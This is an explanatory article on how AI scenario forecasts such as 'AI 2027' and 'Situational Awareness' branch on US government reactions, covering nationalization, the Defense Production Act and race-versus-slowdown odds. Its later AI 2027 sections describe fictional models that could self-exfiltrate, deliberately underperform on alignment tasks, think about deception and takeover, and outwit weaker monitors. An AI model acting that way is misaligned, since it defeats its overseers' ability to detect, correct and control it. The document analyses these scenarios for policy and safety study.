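# How AI scenario forecasts branch on government reaction to rising capability

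## What a branching scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence (AI) and the world's response to it might unfold, offered as a guess about the future. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is the most discussed example. It follows an invented American company month by month as its systems overtake human researchers, and then gives two endings. A forecast with more than one continuation, like this one, is called branching. Several of the best-known AI forecasts branch when governments respond to systems that have begun to alarm them. The US government races China, slows its own companies down, takes them over, or makes a deal with China, and the rest of the story follows from that choice.

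Branching on government reaction makes the forecast depend heavily on a guess about politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues could extend trends in computing power and test scores to forecast 2025 and 2026, but no comparable trend exists for how a president responds to bad news from an adviser.

### Stories, estimates and plans

Most forecasts of public affairs answer a question with a number. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely it was that a project led by the US government would be the first to build and acquire a defined level of advanced AI, assuming the United States got there first by 2035. The average answer was 34% (40% among the experts and 28% among the forecasters), with an average uncertainty range of 11% to 61%. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users'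 forecasts, the chance that the US government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029 was 23% in mid-2026. Anyone can score such a forecast once the date has passed, but it leaves out who would give the order, what would alarm them and what the companies would do next.

A story supplies all of that but is much more likely to be wrong. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, why anyone should trust a forecast that reads like science fiction. Kokotajlo conceded that a full story will certainly get many things wrong, and he recommended ordinary forecasting alongside it. But he argued that writing out every step shows whether the steps are consistent with each other. A future that seemed absurd may turn out to consist of reasonable moves, and one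 that seemed likely may have plot holes that nobody can fix.

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, writes scenario forecasts itself and points out another weakness of the form in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. A narrator cannot gracefully write that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability" and has to pick an outcome, so readers cannot tell the confident steps from the toss-ups. The group also warns that people rate an event as more likely once they can picture it in detail, which applies to scenario writers as much as to readers.

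The older kind of scenario, which companies and governments use for planning, does not predict what will happen. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, states that its set of AI futures is "not predictive". Its staff took nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which allow 512 combinations, threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Such a set succeeds if policymakers who have prepared for all of its futures are not caught by surprise, even though most of those futures never happen. Other scenarios are advocacy. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described the later *AI 2040: Plan A* as a proposal, not a prediction. A forecast, a planning scenario and a proposal can all have dates, characters and a plot, but only the forecast is proved wrong if governments behave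 differently.

### From one path to several

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), the forerunner of the AI stories, has no branches. Kokotajlo wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, starting with a history of 2022 and building each later year on the one before, up to 2026. The aim was to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it, as storytellers usually do. In an unfinished draft of 2027, AI took over the world. Kokotajlo found that part difficult to write and published the rest without it.

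Collier reviewed the essay in 2026 and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had expected developers to shift from building bigger models to running models for longer, in systems of cooperating parts, and useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. His largest miss was predicting that propaganda would have split the internet into separate political territories by then.

Governments do little in the essay. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, various countries pass patchy rules against AI propaganda, and Western politicians are too shaped by that propaganda to do more. The chip controls can be checked against what happened, since Kokotajlo placed them in 2024 and the United States imposed them in 2022. This is only one case, but here the government acted sooner than a forecaster with unusually good instincts expected.

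A single-path forecast also hides its assumption about how governments will react. The 2021 essay shows Western governments paralyzed but does not show what would have followed had they acted. A branching forecast shows the alternative too. The *branch point* is the moment from which the author tells two or more different futures. The *common path* is everything before it, which all the endings share. The *branch weight* is the probability that the author, or someone else, gives to one branch.

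A branch weight is a conditional probability that applies only if the story has come true up to the branch point. Forecasters were already asking conditional questions before *AI 2027*. At a 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, teams estimated the odds of a policy response, such as limits on computing power, both if an alarming event had occurred and if it had not (*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (2023) describes the method). *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024) describes an exercise in which participants read one another's stories and considered what they would expect next if they had watched events unfold that far.

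The chance that an ending comes about as written is the chance that the common path is right multiplied by the weight of the branch. If a common path has a 10% chance of being roughly right and its slowdown branch has a weight of 40%, the slowdown ending has a 4% chance. A reader who remembers only "40% slowdown" overestimates that chance tenfold. Including a branch also doesn't imply that it has any particular weight. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the darker ending of *AI 2027* first, then added the other because they wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome as well.

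### The technical premises

*Compute* is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that about half of AI progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms. AI that can do AI research speeds up the algorithmic half. If it triples the pace, a three-month government review spans nine months' worth of algorithmic progress at the old pace, while committees, courts and legislatures work no faster than before. This is why automated AI research leaves governments less time to react in nearly all of these scenarios.

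The *lead* is the number of months by which one AI project is ahead of its nearest rival, which in these scenarios is usually Chinese. It determines how long Washington can hold its own companies back before China catches up. The Centre for Future Generations calls an American lead narrow when it is under a year, and reasons that governments could intervene more easily with one developer far ahead of all the others. *AI 2027* has the best Chinese company about six months behind in mid-2026. Metaculus users expected the American lead on January 1, 2027 to be about two months on each of three benchmark measures. If they are right, a slowdown that relies on the lead has less time available than *AI 2027* supposed.

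An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Developers cannot write goals directly into a modern AI system. They train it on examples and written principles, then infer its goals from its behavior. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a model that fabricates fewer results as its training goes on, which could mean that it has become honest or that it has become better at lying. Developers can quickly show a government minister that a model can break into computers, but they may disagree among themselves about evidence that it is misaligned.

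*Nationalization* means that the state takes ownership or direct command of AI companies. American law permits this, but the Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it seizes. Porcaro (2026) gives the simplest case in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, where a company with 100 million shares at $2 each would cost $200 million. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion at the time, but Porcaro thinks the government might get it for far less.

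Under *soft nationalization* the company stays formally private, and the state controls it through contracts, security rules, committee seats or emergency powers. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay that popularized the idea among AI policy researchers, lists thirteen sets of such levers, including permanent government liaisons inside laboratories, seats on company boards and official approval before large training runs. It predicts that Washington will use these levers one after another and resort to outright ownership only if they fail. The forecasters and experts whom Anderson-Samways and Delaney consulted also thought arrangements short of nationalization more likely. They put the probability of a government-led project at 34%, made up of 14 points for a consortium under government leadership, 9 for a single private contractor, 4 for a nationalized company, 4 for a government laboratory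 and 3 for legal compulsion of a private company.

For that last possibility, the obvious tool is the *Defense Production Act*, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War and which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them first. Title III provides loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production, and Title VII includes a power to demand information from businesses. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the routine use of Title I, which gives government orders for an existing product priority, from its wider powers to compel new work and allocate services, which presidents have hardly used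 since the Korean War. Whether the Act could force an AI company to make something it does not already sell is unsettled. A president who wanted to stop research would probably have to rely on the allocation power, since none of the three titles, as the Research Service describes them, contains a plain power to halt it. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times, but it let the Act lapse between October and November 2025.

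### The four steps of a government reaction

In any scenario, a government reaction has four steps. Officials notice what the AI can do. Someone with authority decides to act. That person uses an instrument, such as a law, a contract, an order or a treaty. The instrument then changes how fast or how safely companies develop AI. Scenario writers often combine these steps in one sentence, such as "the White House steps in", which hides their guesses about how one step leads to the next.

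In an invented example of a slowdown, an American company trains a model that can break into power-grid software faster than utilities can repair it, and that also does much of the company's own research. A Chinese rival is five months behind. The company shows its test results to officials, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to stop anyone from building on the model for three months. Engineers use the time to find and fix the cause of the model sometimes concealing its mistakes. When training resumes, the company still has a two-month lead.

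In each of the following versions, one step fails and the result is a race. If the company keeps the results to itself, officials have nothing to react to and training continues. If officials see the results but two departments argue for four months over which of them is responsible, the Chinese company has almost caught up before anyone signs an order, and a halt has become very hard to defend. If the president signs an order but a judge suspends it because the Act has never been used this way, the company keeps training while the lawyers argue. If the halt holds but spies copy the model in the first week of the halt, the Chinese company catches up and the president lifts the halt to keep up.

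A slowdown is also less likely than the race because it requires several steps to succeed. If a forecaster thinks each of four steps is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the slowdown has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, and the race has the other 59%.

Scenario writers run into these failures in their own drafts. The AI Futures Project wanted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI can replace the best programmers. In the story, the two presidents could easily notice and decide, but they lacked the instrument, because much of the technology for checking that the other side had paused did not yet exist. The project then added a crash program earlier in the plot to develop it. It also finds a failure of the fourth step in proposals to make AI companies legally liable for harm. It argues that a liability law could be in force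 and working and still have no effect on a company that must choose between running a possibly misaligned system and losing a two-month lead.

Even if all four steps succeed, the result can be a race. Officials who notice a powerful model may decide they want more powerful models sooner, and most of the instruments described above serve that purpose at least as well as they serve slowing development. The Defense Production Act, for example, is designed to increase industrial production through measures such as priority orders and loans for new capacity.

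## Situational Awareness: a government AI project by 2027 or 2028

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, makes the best-known argument that the US government will respond to powerful AI by building more of it. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and was raising money for an investment fund when the series came out. The fourth chapter, *The Project*, forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will run some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do cognitive work at least as well as people. It forecasts superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by 2030. The scenario has no branch point, and Aschenbrenner considers government involvement inevitable. He leaves open when it begins, which allies join and whether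 officials run the project well.

### How the Project comes about

Aschenbrenner expected AI to shock people in stages. Around 2025 or 2026, it would solve problems better than people with doctorates and earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, models trained on computing clusters worth over $100 billion would start to automate software engineering and other office work. Officials would grow frightened around 2026 or 2027 and ask whether the country needed an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. The intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make it many times faster, would be underway by 2028 or 2029.

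The reaction builds gradually as scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations speed this up, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that breaks into critical systems by itself. Aschenbrenner also thinks it fairly likely that a spy scandal will play a major part, because the discovery that Chinese agents had penetrated the leading American companies would give every member of Congress a strong opinion. These examples would alarm officials about enemies and terrorists, but none is evidence that a model is misaligned, so they give officials more reason to take control of the technology than to slow it down.

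Aschenbrenner expects government control that stops short of outright nationalization, though he does not rule nationalization out. The companies might work for the Department of Defense as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or cloud providers, AI companies and the government might form a joint venture. The companies would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, since Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released with the essays, he added that the government might use the Defense Production Act to direct all of a company's compute to itself. That would be an extreme form of soft nationalization. Even so, he calls the arrangement unusually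 private for a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one.

He does not say who would give the order or under what law the companies would merge, calling such details "a story for another day." *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) later addressed part of that question, setting out four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct government control.

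### Why companies would lose control

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence would decide wars. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter before *The Project*, Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. An American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that if billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research within a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would open a similar gap. A lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

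The Gulf War shows how much a generation's advantage in weapons helps an army that already has them, but not that AI could design, test and manufacture such weapons in a year or two. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down, but argues that superhuman hacking alone might disable an enemy's forces before anyone built a new factory. For his forecast, it is enough that officials believe the claim, even if it is false.

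Aschenbrenner also rules out the other branches because he expects AI to give a decisive military advantage. He calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful", because a country that broke it and raced ahead for a few months could gain a permanent lead. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The Project could still choose to slow down, and could spend six months on safety if it had a two-year lead but not if it had a two-month lead. Aschenbrenner imagines officials considering a three-month delay to a training run just as they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He does not say what they decide, and a branching forecast would split at that decision.

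Aschenbrenner's second premise is security, which he thinks is enough on its own to require a government project. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Lock Down the Labs* notes that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the companies, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where stopping North Korea takes level 3 and stopping the most capable states takes level 4. Companies also leak algorithmic secrets, the ideas behind better training, which a researcher can pass on in an hour's conversation. They have little incentive to stop the leaks, because a company whose precautions slow its research by 10% falls behind its rivals, even if the country would gain from every company taking them. Only the government can vet staff as intelligence agencies do, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers against attack.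 One security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out private effort, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less take a government project.

This is a good case for government guards but a weaker one for a merger. Patel preferred an arrangement in which several companies kept competing, consulted the White House before large training runs and got government help with security. Aschenbrenner replied by asking whether a chief executive would then be the one to launch cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the leading American models on a fraction of their budget by using published papers and reverse engineering, which tighter security would not have prevented.

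The third premise is that no startup can handle superintelligence. Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government, and that a rogue employee perhaps could too. He trusts the Constitution, courts and military chain of command because they have lasted for more than two centuries, whereas the special governance of AI companies collapsed at its first test, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within five days. He considers ordinary regulation too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. Patel answered that a president could use superintelligence for a coup as easily as a chief executive could, and that nationalization cannot be undone, so the government should wait for better evidence. This is a serious objection to the Project as a policy but a weaker one to the forecast, since presidents rarely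 refuse power because they might abuse it.

### The pandemic and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner calls the US government dysfunctional but expects it to act on AI, partly because of how quickly it responded to Covid. In late February 2020, when he was buying masks and betting against the stock market, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

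The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a warning that Albert Einstein sent to the president in 1939, and the government set up a committee. Szilard's colleague Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

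In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, Leicht points out that Aschenbrenner expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence and describes early AGI as fairly tame. Early AGI is therefore unlikely to frighten officials, and once it stops being tame there is hardly time to build a large project. A government response within a few weeks, as in the pandemic, would fit that window, but one that took more than two years, as with the bomb, would not. Aschenbrenner could reply that a spy scandal or a hacking demonstration might come well before AGI. He also concedes that the government will probably be late and clumsy. But a project that starts after China has copied the weights would fulfill his forecast and still come too late to serve much of its purpose.

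The comparisons also give uncertain support for the form of control he expects. The government built the bomb itself partly because nobody else was going to pay for it. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year now, and private investors had committed roughly that much to Stargate, a single data-center venture. The successful part of the pandemic response was arguably Operation Warp Speed, in which the government promised to buy vaccines in advance and private companies developed them. Patel made this point, and Aschenbrenner agreed that the Project would look more like Warp Speed, which makes it more believable but much less like the Manhattan Project.

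Two episodes in which the government eventually acted on a vast scale are also a selective sample. Aschenbrenner himself raises a counterexample, climate change, when he dismisses AI treaties by asking how the climate treaties have gone. Scientists saw that threat coming for decades, but it led to no Manhattan Project. The response to AI could follow the same pattern if its dangers stay gradual or disputed.

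### Forecast and recommendation

Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", yet most of the chapter argues that the Project is necessary. The New Atlantis wrote that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. He combines the two when he writes that the AGI effort "will need to be, will be, integrally a defense project". The need for the Project supports his prediction only if officials recognize that need and can act on it. Yet he considers better security even more urgent, and he expects companies and officials to fail to provide it.

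Aschenbrenner is nearly certain because he reasons backwards from the arrival of superintelligence. He argues that the government would step in if a company built it tomorrow, and reports that most of his friends in San Francisco find this obvious once they consider it. Policy experts in Washington first told Patel that nationalization was legally very hard, then conceded that superintelligence probably would be nationalized. Those answers concern a government that already knows what it is facing, so they are weak evidence about whether it will know by 2028, or whether it will want a merged project rather than contracts and guards.

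The claim is also more likely to come true because it is broad, since anything from a defense contract to outright state ownership can count as the Project. Even so, Aschenbrenner is far more confident than Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasters and experts, who gave a government-led project a 34% chance. He was more cautious talking to Patel than in print, calling his story the "modal version of this decade". That means the single most likely version, which can still have a probability well below half.

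Publishing such a forecast can also help it come true. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national effort, credits Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea into the mainstream and cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's formal recommendation for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner's policy advocacy could also benefit his fund's investments, and that essayists, unlike financial analysts, have no duty to disclose such conflicts of interest.

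### Whether investors would pay for it

Leicht's best-known objection is that companies may not invest enough to meet Aschenbrenner's timeline, which requires them to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the way to AGI. If they expect foreign spies to target them and their own government to take AGI from them, Leicht asks, "then why try to build it at all?" Progress might stall, or companies might tacitly agree to stop just short of whatever would alarm Washington.

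Suppose an investor pays $100 for a stake in a company that has a one-in-five chance of building AGI. The stake will be worth $1,000 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the expected payout is $200. If the government is certain to take over a successful company and pay $300 for the stake, the expected payout falls to $60 and the investor stays away. If the chance of a takeover is 50%, the expected payout is $130 and the investment still makes sense. Even a certain takeover is acceptable if the compensation is more than $500. The objection therefore holds only if investors expect both a takeover and low compensation.

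Investors did put money into AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic alone, about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors may not have expected a takeover. Aschenbrenner held this view in 2024, when he told Patel that markets had not yet taken AGI into account. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus also lists the Pentagon among its risks, but Porcaro thinks it may leave out seizure by the government. If investors did not expect a takeover, Leicht's argument has not been tested, and the markets' calm is slight evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast.

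Aschenbrenner's own conduct is the best evidence against Leicht's argument. In 2024 he told Patel that his fund had to "get it right on nationalization", and that he expected governments to respect property rights. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund's latest letter backs Anthropic. He is only one investor, and an unusual one, but Leicht's argument implies that he should not have invested.

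Leicht also worries that companies would hide their progress to avoid a takeover, and this worry is harder to answer. They could understate what their models can do, or save up compute and skip a generation so that no intermediate model alarms officials. This would be difficult if the companies are as Aschenbrenner describes them, with thousands of employees who know the important secrets and some who discuss them at parties. But if companies tighten security as he urges, they will also find it easier to keep secrets from Washington, unless the government guards those secrets itself.

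### Whether AGI comes in time

The rest of the scenario depends on AGI arriving by 2027. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in the law and national security outlet Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argues that this date takes four leaps of faith: that GPT-4 was as capable as a bright high school student, that models can reason, that training data will not run short and that researchers will stop models from making things up. The evidence was reasonable for August 2024. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of five-digit arithmetic problems right, and the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%.

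OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, about three months after Aschenbrenner predicted that such models would bring a large jump in ability. Dubach reports that the leading model's score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 60% when Aschenbrenner was writing to 94.3% by May 2026. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes the New Yorker writer Stephen Witt, who finds that AI now outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks and that spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defense budget, both as Aschenbrenner forecast. Aschenbrenner's political forecasts had mostly not come true by Dubach's cutoff in May 2026, though some of their deadlines were still ahead. Dubach's explanation is that political coalitions don't follow regular trends the way computing and energy do.

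Kannegieter's warning about policy does not depend on the benchmarks. Leaders who believe they have only a few years to win a contest for survival can justify almost anything, including nationalizing the companies and shutting out foreign researchers whose work might have made AI safer. Kannegieter's precedents are the red scares and the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbors would follow, which helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that panic is worst when officials get involved late, so they should spend the next few years preparing. But the officials who acted on the domino theory had years to prepare and were still wrong about the stakes.

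## AI 2027 up to the committee vote

*AI 2027*, published ten months after Aschenbrenner's essays, gives the US government much the same choice he left open, between delaying for safety and racing China, and then describes both outcomes. The two versions share a single storyline from mid-2025 to October 2027. It centers on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4, and each speeds up the research that produces the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a multiplier. At 10x, the company makes ten months' worth of algorithmic progress every month.

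### A contract and 250 people

The US government controls OpenBrain mainly through a contract. In late 2026, when AI is speeding up the company's research by half or more, the Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain directly for hacking, data analysis and research. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, and give it the highest priority rating for a defense order. They are not at all confident in this detail and chose it to be concrete. But the later security requirements, the staff clearances and the committee itself are all additions to this contract, so each needs OpenBrain's agreement, which the company gives because it wants to stay on good terms with the president.

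OpenBrain briefs the executive branch for the same reason. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Congress and the courts could not stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. The White House can also do OpenBrain favors, such as overriding state laws or slowing its competitors.

By January 2027, about 250 people other than Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. About 200 work for OpenBrain, and only ten of those work on alignment, the effort to give an AI the goals its developers intend. The other 50 are officials from the White House, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the government's cybersecurity agency and the US AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models. The group includes no legislators or judges, so for most of the story the government's reaction comes from a few dozen people in the executive branch.

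### February 2027: the briefing and the theft

Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research. It is almost as good at hacking as the best people, and thousands of copies can work at once. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to break into outside servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection, although the tests do not show that it would try to.

When OpenBrain presents Agent-2 in February, officials are most interested in its hacking ability. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is current. Someone raises the idea of nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staff member writes the president a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." The president puts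 off any major step and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

The new requirements come too late to stop Chinese agents from stealing Agent-2. The agents use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers, and they finish in under two hours. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

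Aschenbrenner expected a spy scandal to rouse Congress, but Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no reaction to the theft from Congress or the public. The theft leads to tighter security and a stronger sense of being in a race with China, but OpenBrain keeps its owners, chief executive and research plan.

### Clearances, then contingency plans

In March, OpenBrain finishes an early version of Agent-3, which writes code better than the best human programmers and runs in 200,000 copies. The president and his advisers see it at a briefing in May and agree that AGI is probably imminent, but they disagree about what that implies. They settle for tighter security, requiring everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers lose their positions, the last group because of fears that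 they might become whistleblowers. One spy remains at the company. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI institute before "deployment", but it counts only release to outsiders as deployment, so it tells the institute nothing.

In July, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and prepares to sell a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside testers retrain that version on public biological data and find that it then gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions for making a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model file would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. This is the most alarming thing officials have learned so far, but they do nothing about it. OpenBrain releases the model but keeps it on its own servers, where it reliably refuses such requests. Rival American companies lobby that month for rules to slow OpenBrain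 down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side.

By August the multiplier has reached 25x, and the White House finally takes the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. It tightens export controls on chips, orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections and wiretaps the company's employees, which catches the last spy. It gives close allies limited access to Agent-3. Officials also prepare for events that have not happened yet:

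- If the American lead is in danger, the president could use the Defense Production Act to take the datacenters of the other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20% to 50%, against 10% for DeepCent.
- As a last resort, the Pentagon plans military strikes on Chinese datacenters.
- A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Its main worry is that the AI would escape and ally itself with a foreign enemy, and it agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for any datacenter where something suspicious happens.
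- Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty for AI, including a joint halt to research if either country finds evidence of a rogue system. Large datacenters are hard to hide, which would help with enforcement, but officials prefer to lengthen the American lead.

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that seizing the datacenters would be a political and legal "nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might buy them off. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* finds that a literal reading of the Act's allocation power could allow a government monopoly on compute. It adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

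The president also wonders in August whether the AIs are entirely on America's side. OpenBrain replies that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. The company's researchers, however, disagree about what Agent-3 is trying to do and have no way to check. The president has asked the right question two months before the crisis, but only the company can answer it, so the government's response fails at the stage of noticing the problem.

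Almost every measure the government takes before October protects secrets, weakens China or calms the public, and some speed up the race. The only safeguard against the AI itself is the shutdown system, which nobody uses when something suspicious happens in September.

### China centralizes first

China's government acts much earlier. In mid-2026, DeepCent trails OpenBrain, and export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leader, who had distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, gives in to hawks in the Communist Party and begins to nationalize AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent and share their algorithms, data and compute. More than 80% of China's new chips go to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

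China acts because it is behind, without first being alarmed by a dangerous model. One person makes the decision, and no lawsuits or shareholders slow it down. When the US president orders cyberattacks eight months later, 40% of China's AI compute is already at the site and off the internet, so the attacks fail. By August 2027 the share is 60%.

Centralization does not solve China's main problem, a lack of chips, and it gives Pentagon planners one obvious target at Tianwan. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and works at about half its pace, even with the stolen Agent-2, and American companies together have 70% of the world's compute. China therefore has good reason to want a treaty, but American diplomats reject its approaches. Beijing's other options are another theft or an attack on Taiwan, where a single manufacturer makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

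China's steps all come before the branch point, so they are the same in both futures. AI 2027 therefore explores two American reactions but only one Chinese reaction to falling behind. If China had accepted staying a few months behind, or had spread its compute over many companies, the pressure on Washington would have changed well before October 2027.

### The leak

Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The model is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part aimed at honesty. It intends to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

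OpenBrain's alignment researchers notice signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and circulate an internal memo. The safety team asks to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and they fear losing the lead to China.

In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas to officials, executives and researchers. Many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority, because of both jobs and misalignment, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, which India, Israel, Russia and China support.

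By now the White House worries that the AI might be misaligned, that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and that voters are angry about their jobs. It amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees and the company's leaders jointly manage OpenBrain. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts but backs down when OpenBrain's employees protest. It then announces that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has established the necessary oversight.

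In AI 2027, the government reacts more strongly in October because a leak makes the memo public, not because Agent-4 has become more capable since September. For the previous eight months, a small group had responded to each new capability by tightening security slightly. Within weeks of the leak, the government has a say in whether OpenBrain may use its best model at all. The intervention is still mild, since the White House does not use the Defense Production Act and OpenBrain's leaders sit on the committee that oversees them.

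The government reaches the branch point only because of two pieces of luck. First, Agent-4 is caught, although Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that it would not have been, since it is smarter than the systems that monitor it. Second, someone leaks the memo, even though OpenBrain had spent the summer removing likely whistleblowers. If, for illustration, each event had a 50% chance, only a quarter of the futures with a misaligned Agent-4 would reach the vote, and in most of the others OpenBrain would have kept going. Even if the committee were equally likely to vote either way, the slowdown would happen in only about one in eight of these futures.

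### The case before the committee

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, citing three kinds of evidence. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately underperforming on those tasks. Probes, detectors trained to recognize patterns inside a model associated with bad behavior, show Agent-4 apparently thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. OpenBrain has also deliberately built misaligned models as test subjects and found that its methods could not reliably detect the misalignment or train it away.

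The other researchers and the executives answer that this evidence is inconclusive. They say that probes often raise false alarms, and that Agent-4 has to think about deception when it does alignment research. The experiments on deliberately misaligned models, they argue, show only that OpenBrain could miss misalignment if Agent-4 had it. Some of them add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers while Agent-3 monitors it. This is their weakest argument, because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and Agent-3 can no longer understand the internal language Agent-4 thinks in.

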